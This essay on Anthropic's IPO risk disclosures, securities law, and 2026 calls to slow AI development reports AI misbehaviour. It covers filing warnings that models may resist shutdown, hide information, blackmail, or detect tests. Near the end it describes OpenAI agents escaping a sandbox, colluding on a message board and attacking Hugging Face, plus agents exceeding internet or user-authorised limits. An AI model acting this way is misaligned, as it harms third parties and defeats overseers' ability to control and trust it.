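The warnings are as large as the promises. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused them or gave them a high degree of autonomy. It warned that its models might resist being shut down, hide information or behave in ways resembling blackmail. In the September draft it admitted that models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. According to International Business Times UK's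 *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the risk factors run to more than 70,000 words and include the possibility that AI models are sentient and that the public will object to "digital slavery".

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build their successors, could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too fast for anyone to test them properly. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing in his newsletter thezvi, concluded that recursive self-improvement was also Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

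In a later, more specific version of the filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had already used AI to help develop models and had not recognised some jumps in their abilities until development was finished, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. It said AI might soon speed up its research sharply, although it had not judged any existing model to have crossed that threshold. It promised to keep people involved in building its models even if it no longer needed their help.

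Anthropic also told investors that it might not be able to insure itself. It wrote that even the insurance industry "in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This matters to shareholders because insurance normally limits what a company can lose. The warning is also a better guide to the scale of the problem than most of the list, because insurers specialise in pricing disasters.

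The closest comparison is SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and sold shares to the public in June 2026.

| | Pages of risk factors | Pages in the document | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September draft | about 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic, public filing | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX | about 38 | 277 | 14% |

Anthropic devoted about twice as large a share of its document to risk as SpaceX did. The comparison is rough, because SpaceX mainly launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and page counts depend on how lawyers write. But both companies build frontier AI and are subject to the same disclosure law, so the law alone can't explain why Anthropic wrote 93 pages.

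### Extraordinary or understated?

Many readers found the filing astonishing. Wang and Soni thought that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Tobacco companies tell investors about lawsuits over customers' deaths, but cigarettes don't threaten humanity's survival. In the Reuters analysis that The Straits Times carried, Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry at the University of Washington, said AI was a departure from earlier technology because its builders called it both world-changing and dangerous. She said companies that went public in the 1990s dotcom boom could promise "big, safe growth".

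In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Michael Hiltzik called the filing "an extraordinary document" but thought it went only a little further than most prospectuses, which usually contain a good deal of conjecture and aspiration. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, likewise told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

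Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot". In his view, it mentioned existential risk only briefly and impersonally, and treated aligning AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

His view makes more sense when the filing is compared with what Anthropic's own staff say. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science and puts the risk of extinction at over 10%, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as quoted by Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The State of AI, a newsletter, also quotes him as saying that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The filing's warning that AI "could pose" existential risks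 is much milder than these statements, even if it is extraordinary by Wall Street's standards.

### Why companies must list their own dangers

Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, after the crash of 1929, on the principle that a company may sell almost any investment if it tells buyers the truth about it. The SEC reviews what companies disclose but does not judge whether their shares are worth buying. Its rules require a company to explain the important factors that make the investment speculative or risky. To discourage padding, the SEC has since 2020 required any company that writes more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a summary of no more than two pages.

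Companies still have a strong reason to write more. Under Section 11 of the Act, buyers can sue if the filing contained an important false statement or left out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Damages depend mainly on how far the shares have fallen below the price buyers paid, with that price capped at the offer price. In the week after the IPO, Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). If a court found a serious misstatement and valued the shares at that level, buyers of all 980 million shares could together claim about $9 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that part of the fall had other causes.

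A specific warning can defeat such a claim. In 1988 Donald Trump's casino business sold $675 million of bonds to finish the Taj Mahal in Atlantic City, and said in the prospectus that it believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. The casino got into difficulty, and bondholders sued. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against them because the prospectus had also explained in detail why the casino might not earn enough. Lawyers call this the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. It does not protect a company that only warns that all investments carry risk.

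In 1995 Congress added a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that carry meaningful warnings. The rule excludes initial public offerings, in which investors have no record of public reporting to check forecasts against. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the older court doctrine for the forecasts in its prospectus, which gave it a good reason to write detailed warnings. Now that it is a public company, it can use the safe harbour for later forecasts.

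A company also cannot describe a problem as only a possibility when it has already happened. The SEC accused Facebook of telling investors that others might misuse its users' data when Facebook already knew that a researcher had passed such data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the charge. Anthropic's lawyers probably had cases like this in mind when they decided how to describe the jumps in ability that its researchers had missed.

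### When claims about AI are false

American regulators have also punished companies for exaggerating what their AI can do, a practice people in the industry call "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges. Delphia had told clients that it fed their data into its prediction models, but the SEC found that it had not.

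In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines and Romania were completing them by hand.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices claims made to consumers, took action against DoNotPay for advertising "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission said DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

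These cases all concerned what a product could do at the time, which investigators could check. Forecasts are much harder to challenge. In *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned opinions in the kind of filing that Anthropic made, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it didn't believe what it wrote, or if it hid facts that undermined its opinion. Anthropic could be liable if its executives privately thought Powerful AI was unrealistic, but not simply because it never arrived.

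Companies face far less legal risk for exaggerating dangers than for promising too much, because investors who lose money can hardly complain that the warnings were too strong. A company therefore has a legal reason to list risks that it thinks very unlikely, so a long list is weak evidence that it expects any of them. Investors can learn more when a company admits something specific and embarrassing, such as Anthropic's failure to notice what its own models could do.

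### Sincere warning, legal shield or advertisement?

People have explained Anthropic's warnings in three ways, and each explanation predicts something different about the filing and about what else the company does.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Sincere warning | Anthropic says the same thing elsewhere, and pays a real price to reduce the danger |
| Legal shield | Anthropic covers every risk at length, hedges each one, and admits to failures that have already happened |
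| Advertisement | Anthropic dwells on dangers that make its models sound powerful, and passes over ordinary weaknesses |

The legal explanation fits the form of the risk factors very well, including their length, the repeated "could" and "may", and the passages on sentience. It doesn't explain the warnings about human extinction, because a company needs no legal protection against an event that would leave nobody to sue it. Listing such dangers in a prospectus protects Anthropic against shareholders who say they weren't told, but it also gives the company's other opponents evidence that it knew. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a group of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm.

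Lawyers may still have had little choice about mentioning extinction. If Anthropic had left it out and a lesser disaster had then led governments to restrict its models, shareholders could have pointed to Hubinger's posts and asked why the company hadn't told them about a danger its staff discussed on social media. The legal and sincere explanations therefore support each other, because Anthropic's legal reason to disclose the danger came partly from its staff having already said they believed in it.

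Critics were calling the warnings advertising before the filing. When Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower AI development, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or making its products sound powerful by calling them dangerous. Boston 25 News makes a milder claim, that AI's enormous risk and potential are together Anthropic's main selling point.

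This fits the founders' letter better than the risk factors. An advertiser would not volunteer that five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, that many customers can leave at any time, or that it does not know whether its spending on safety will pay off. It would also not keep the extinction warning as brief and impersonal as Mowshowitz found it. Byron Deeter, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, played down the warnings on television in September, saying that "people are just reacting to a draft". He stood to gain from a successful IPO, so he presumably didn't think talk of extinction was helping to sell the shares.

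The best test of Anthropic's sincerity is what it has given up. Its own figures don't help much. Wang and Soni report that safety work took roughly 6% of its research computing during a sample week in July, but without comparable figures from its rivals, investors can't tell whether a careless company would have spent less. Anthropic also released a more powerful model ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

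On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". These statements gave investors little evidence of his commitment, because he did not say how anyone would know when a system was safe enough. By the end of November he had also postponed the main training run of Anthropic's next leading model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German report on the shares. The postponement is better evidence, because delay is expensive in an industry where customers follow the newest model.

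The founders' voting control is harder to interpret. It lets them choose safety over profit without asking shareholders, and Anthropic warned that their decisions "may conflict with short-, medium- or long-term financial interests". But founders who cared only about power would want the same control, so it does not show investors whether the founders are careful.

Founders can also send a signal by keeping their shares, because people who know a company is in trouble would rather sell. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket*. The seven co-founders together held shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. If they held similar amounts, each of the Amodeis sold a little over 1% of their shares. Keeping the rest suggests that they expect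 the business to do well, but it isn't evidence of whether they expect AI to be safe.

### What the share price can and can't show

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings, but the price soon became volatile. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), another German report, provides the daily closing prices up to 25 November, and *Anthropic-Aktie* and AiSeek provide the last two.

| Date, 2026 | Price at close |
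|---|---|
| 18 November (offer price) | $83.00 |
| 19 November | $97.17 |
| 20 November | $88.91 |
| 23 November | $87.64 |
| 24 November | $81.91 |
| 25 November | $82.79 |
| 27 November | about $91.88 |
| 30 November | $106.45 |

Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares opened at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, but lost much of that gain by the close, as American share indexes hit seven-month lows. They fell below the offer price in their fourth session. Among the 12 largest American IPOs since 2008, only Uber and Facebook did so sooner, according to Ali (2026) in *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session*. One analyst, quoted by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, called the fall "the real price discovery". That looked premature a week later, when the shares had recovered.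 They traded at about $110 on 1 December, according to AskTraders' *Anthropic Shares Trade 32% Above $83 IPO Price*.

Nobody has established a single cause for the fall. Market commentators mentioned a general drop in technology shares, the high valuation and the prospect that existing holders would soon be free to sell. The Korea Times reported that investors worried about the cost of data centres, rising debt and whether the returns would justify either. Oppenheimer, an investment bank, forecast that Anthropic would have $275.1 billion in revenue in 2028, but forecasts like this assume that there will still be customers.

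An investor who agrees with Hubinger's extinction warning and one who thinks it is nonsense could value Anthropic shares at the same price, so the price is not proof that investors think the warning is false. Suppose someone believes AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and is choosing between Anthropic shares and a government bond. If everyone dies, both are equally useless, so the 10% chance is no reason to prefer the bond. Mowshowitz made the same point about Anthropic's own shares and bonds, which in that case would "perform identically".

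Interest rates might be a better guide. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect either extinction or enormous wealth have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher inflation-adjusted interest rates. But rates also rise for many other reasons. In late November 2026, markets expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise rates because of persistent inflation.

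Share prices can still reflect the risk of smaller disasters, because shareholders would survive to bear the losses. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said the more immediate question for investors was what "model misbehavior" would mean for Anthropic's ability to grow. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Its shares could then fall a long way even if its own models had not caused the incident.

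## What do these claims tell regulators?

Anthropic told shareholders that sweeping regulation could hurt its business, yet its chief executive has spent much of 2026 asking for regulation. Officials have to interpret that request, usually while knowing less about the technology than the company does. If they judge badly, the harm may fall on people who own no shares in the company. Scientists put the US government in a similar position in 1939 and 1974, and both times it eventually did much of what they asked.

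### Two warnings that worked

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction five years earlier, and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein, who was far better known, signed it. They wrote that a chain reaction in uranium now seemed almost certain in the near future, and that it was "conceivable – though much less certain" that very powerful bombs would follow. They warned that one such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port.

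They wanted Roosevelt to appoint someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, find money for their experiments and secure a supply of uranium ore. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter in October, and Roosevelt responded by setting up the committee that kept Enrico Fermi waiting for his $6,000. The full programme came only in December 1941, after British physicists had estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and that estimate did more than the letter to get the programme funded.

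Molecular biologists asked for a pause in some of their own research, the opposite of a crash programme. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other used DNA from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

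About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. For riskier work, these included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most American biomedical research, turned the precautions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It could enforce them by withdrawing grants.

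The biologists at Asilomar, which is often held up as a model for AI, had advantages that AI developers lack. Hardly anyone was making money from recombinant DNA in 1974, and the government already funded most of the research, so it needed no new law to regulate the work. The biologists also kept a good deal of control. When Congress considered bills to regulate the research in 1977, many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its guidelines over the next few years, as experience suggested the early fears had been too great.

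Both warnings took about two years to produce serious action: 26 months from the delivery of Einstein's letter to the full bomb programme, and 23 from Berg's letter to the guidelines. OpenAI gave itself only a little longer than that to automate AI research. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

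### "Restrain us" and "help us win"

AI developers have asked both for help to win a race, as Szilard and Einstein did, and for restraint, as Berg and his colleagues did, sometimes in the same document.

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the statement on extinction, Sam Altman gave a Senate subcommittee a more restrained warning: "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. It would test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results, and small companies would be exempt.

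Two years later, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about winning the AI race, he instead said that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be "disastrous" for American leadership. OpenAI had also asked the White House that March to shield developers from a patchwork of state laws.

Altman is unlikely to have changed his position because the danger had shrunk, since the models of 2025 were more capable than those of 2023, though he may have changed his mind sincerely. The larger change was in Washington, where a new administration wanted to hear about beating China. A regulator who had taken the 2023 testimony as a settled view of the danger would have been misled, and relying on the 2025 testimony would have been just as risky.

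The two requests can be consistent. A country that is well ahead has time to be careful, so someone who fears losing control of AI may sincerely want both a large lead and strict rules. But a licence restrains the company that asks for it, while limits on selling chips to China restrain its competitors.

### How legislators wrote catastrophe into law

Legislators restated warnings of "existential" risk in terms a court could apply. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that the most capable models cause harm that spreads widely through society. Its introductory text mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves.

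California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also adopted the language of catastrophe.

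| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
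| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

The penalties differ far more than the language does. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and three per cent of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion. California's fine is therefore mostly symbolic for a large developer, though bad publicity and the law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more.

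Legislators also did not have to settle the argument about superintelligence to pass these laws. Someone who thinks human extinction from AI is a fantasy can still support a rule requiring a company to report when its model helps an attacker shut down a hospital.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The requests became more urgent in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories asked Washington to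 support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but they did not say that it already was.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing frontier development, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026 he thought the models were worth studying and that an extra year or two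 could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

Amodei also asked for help in the essay. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his aim of keeping democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they would have time to be careful. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he proposed, including restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another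 developer's model. Chinese state media focused mainly on this part. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times as calling the plan an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Altman backed the call for a slower pace and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*). He wanted the government's help mainly with international coordination.

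President Trump rejected the idea within days. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026)). Vice President JD Vance was more measured, saying that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, told the companies to slow down if they were frightened and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they faced huge liability if their products enabled a serious cyberattack (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI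 slowdown* (2026)).

A company can pause on its own, as Sacks says, but it may lose customers to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described this problem in July. The companies can't easily solve it by agreement, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. So the companies probably need government permission to slow down together.

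The administration did not reject every form of oversight. It had briefly banned one of Anthropic's advanced models, and in June Trump had signed an order on the review of frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 29 September he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. The signatories promised four layers of checks:

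1. controls inside the company to monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
2. an internal team to check that those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord names no government auditor and no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

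Amodei signed the accord but kept asking for a law. On 30 November he published a sequel to his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it. They would submit to outside testing and embedded evaluators. They would also wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. Authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

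He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts thought his plan would not stop the most dangerous developments. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligence outright. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though Trump could veto whatever they pass.

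### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when rules are shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. In February 2025, Vance warned that a large established company asking for safety rules might be doing so for its own benefit. That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

The argument is strongest when those making it don't accuse anyone of lying. In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they believed drinking was wrong. Bootleggers supported the same laws because they could sell more illegal alcohol when the shops were closed. The Baptists' sincerity made the laws respectable, which also helped the bootleggers. An AI company could contain both kinds of supporter, with researchers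 who fear for humanity and shareholders who want fewer competitors.

Shareholders could gain because much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for any company. If an audit cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its current revenue on it, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 40%. The regulator would also depend on the largest developers to explain the technology, hire from them and lose staff to them. Frightening claims would help justify secrecy and limits on freely downloadable models, which are often the cheapest competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this case against Amodei's November proposals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that regulation for companies with armies of lawyers would let established firms write the rules and shut others out.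 He also complained that Amodei had not considered who would restrain the officials in charge.

The American laws so far do not fit this account well, because their heaviest duties fall on the largest companies. A developer with revenue of $50 million is exempt from nearly all of California's requirements, and one with revenue just over $500 million would spend 4% of it on the hypothetical audit. The critics' argument applies better to the European threshold, which depends on computing power alone and so can cover a much smaller company. The French developer Mistral lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models while the EU was negotiating the Act.

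Lobbying records are also evidence against a united industry plan. According to their federal disclosures, OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which had not joined the public warnings, spent about $24 million in 2024. If rules based on those warnings benefited all large developers, Meta would have good reason to ask for them too.

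The companies have often lobbied against each other or against the rules themselves. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials the previous year that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits after a disaster. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened the bill, then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that opposes state regulation of AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one on the other side.

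This record suggests that companies may want mild rules that keep stricter ones away more than they want rules that crush small rivals. They were most supportive of the rules that required least of them, and much of SB 53 requires them to publish plans and assessments that the leading developers already produced. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy "for real". If so, Anthropic treated the law partly as paperwork, even though it had supported it.

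Amodei's November proposals are harder to dismiss on those grounds. He wants the authorities to be able to block training, and he opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further in most areas. He also insists that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, which Sacks had identified as the industry's real fear. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite. But Anthropic has not always put the point this strongly. Reuters reported in November 2025, in a story carried by the Bulgarian broadcaster Darik, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had long supported a single federal framework instead of differing state rules.

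The suspicion is much more justified when companies ask for help. Limits on distillation might keep dangerous abilities away from careless people, but they would also protect Anthropic from cheap imitations of its main product. Export controls on chips make Chinese models weaker and therefore less competitive. These measures may still be right, but Anthropic would want them even if it had no fear of AI at all, so a regulator learns very little from its requests for them.

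The accord is also open to capture, despite the administration's suspicion of companies that want regulation. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the document allows those standards to become law later. If that happened, six companies would have drafted the rules that apply to them, without smaller developers or critics taking part. The biologists of 1975 also drafted rules for their own work, but they had no product to protect.

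### What have the companies given up?

Officials can look at what companies do as well as what they ask for. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which they wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes promises that carry a political, reputational or financial price for anyone who backs out. The full paper distinguishes four ways of paying:

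- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start and cannot be recovered.
- Instalment costs continue for as long as the commitment lasts.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start but shrink if the sender follows through, as with research on understanding models that later makes them better products.

In one of their examples, Anthropic lost an early lead over ChatGPT because it held back its first chatbot until another company had released a similar one. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman was reportedly unhappy that she had compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

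After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It paused again in September, when an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. Such pauses are expensive, but OpenAI had little choice. Its agents had broken into other companies' computers, and it faced a Senate inquiry and possible lawsuits. A careless company that wanted to stay in business might have done the same. The pauses show that OpenAI would stop after a public failure, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop before one.

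The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorised. This is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI found the problem itself and gave up sales just after Anthropic had launched a competing model. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a faulty product, and customers would have complained. A harder test would be whether a company held back a model that was dangerous because it obeyed its customers perfectly.

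Anthropic's main sacrifice is delaying the first stage of its next model's training from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and began moving more than 100 others. Anthropic can't recover the time it gave up, and it's hard to see what a careless company would have gained by giving it up.

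The delay was still less of a sacrifice than it sounds. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been responding to something else in the essay, since Amodei also wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and the shares of several software companies fell.

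Anthropic is also testing the waiting period it wants written into law, but for only 14 days. If a company trained a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of research on its successor for about 8% of the cycle. A wait of 60 to 90 days would do so for between a third and a half. The trial shows that a waiting period is workable, but it restricts Anthropic far less than the rule Amodei wants Congress to impose.

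For a regulator, embedding outside evaluators may be the most useful of these commitments, because the evaluators can check the others. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to many internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to these in public. Careless companies would have much more to lose from this arrangement than careful ones, because evaluators would find more problems.

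The weakness here is that Anthropic chose the evaluator and can end the arrangement, whereas bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, do not need a bank's invitation. The details of how Anthropic builds its models remain off limits, and both Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted considerable control over what evaluators published.

Anthropic has already withdrawn one important commitment. In its 2023 safety policy, it promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, reasoning that stopping alone would leave less careful developers in front. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a narrow lead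 pushes a developer to cut its precautions, so the new policy removed the promise in the situation where it was most needed.

Breaking the pledge did Anthropic little harm, although the pledge had looked like a case of tying hands. The company took some criticism, and nine months later it held the largest share offering on record. Officials therefore have reason to discount voluntary promises, including those in the accord. The best argument for taking Amodei's request for a law seriously is that his company has shown it will not bind itself to stop while its rivals are close behind. He now says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely but, as thezvi points out, he has not explained how it would find that out.

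## What is different about a technology that acts and helps to build its successor?

Anthropic would find it hard to show that AI cannot be built safely, partly because of the kind of technology it is. People who think the technology itself is unprecedented usually point to four properties. An AI system can act against its makers' instructions, and it can help to build its successor. Nobody can work out its abilities from theory before building it, and it costs little to copy. Each property has a rough precedent in older technologies, so AI may differ from them only in degree.

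### Acting against instructions

The best evidence that AI can exceed its instructions is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

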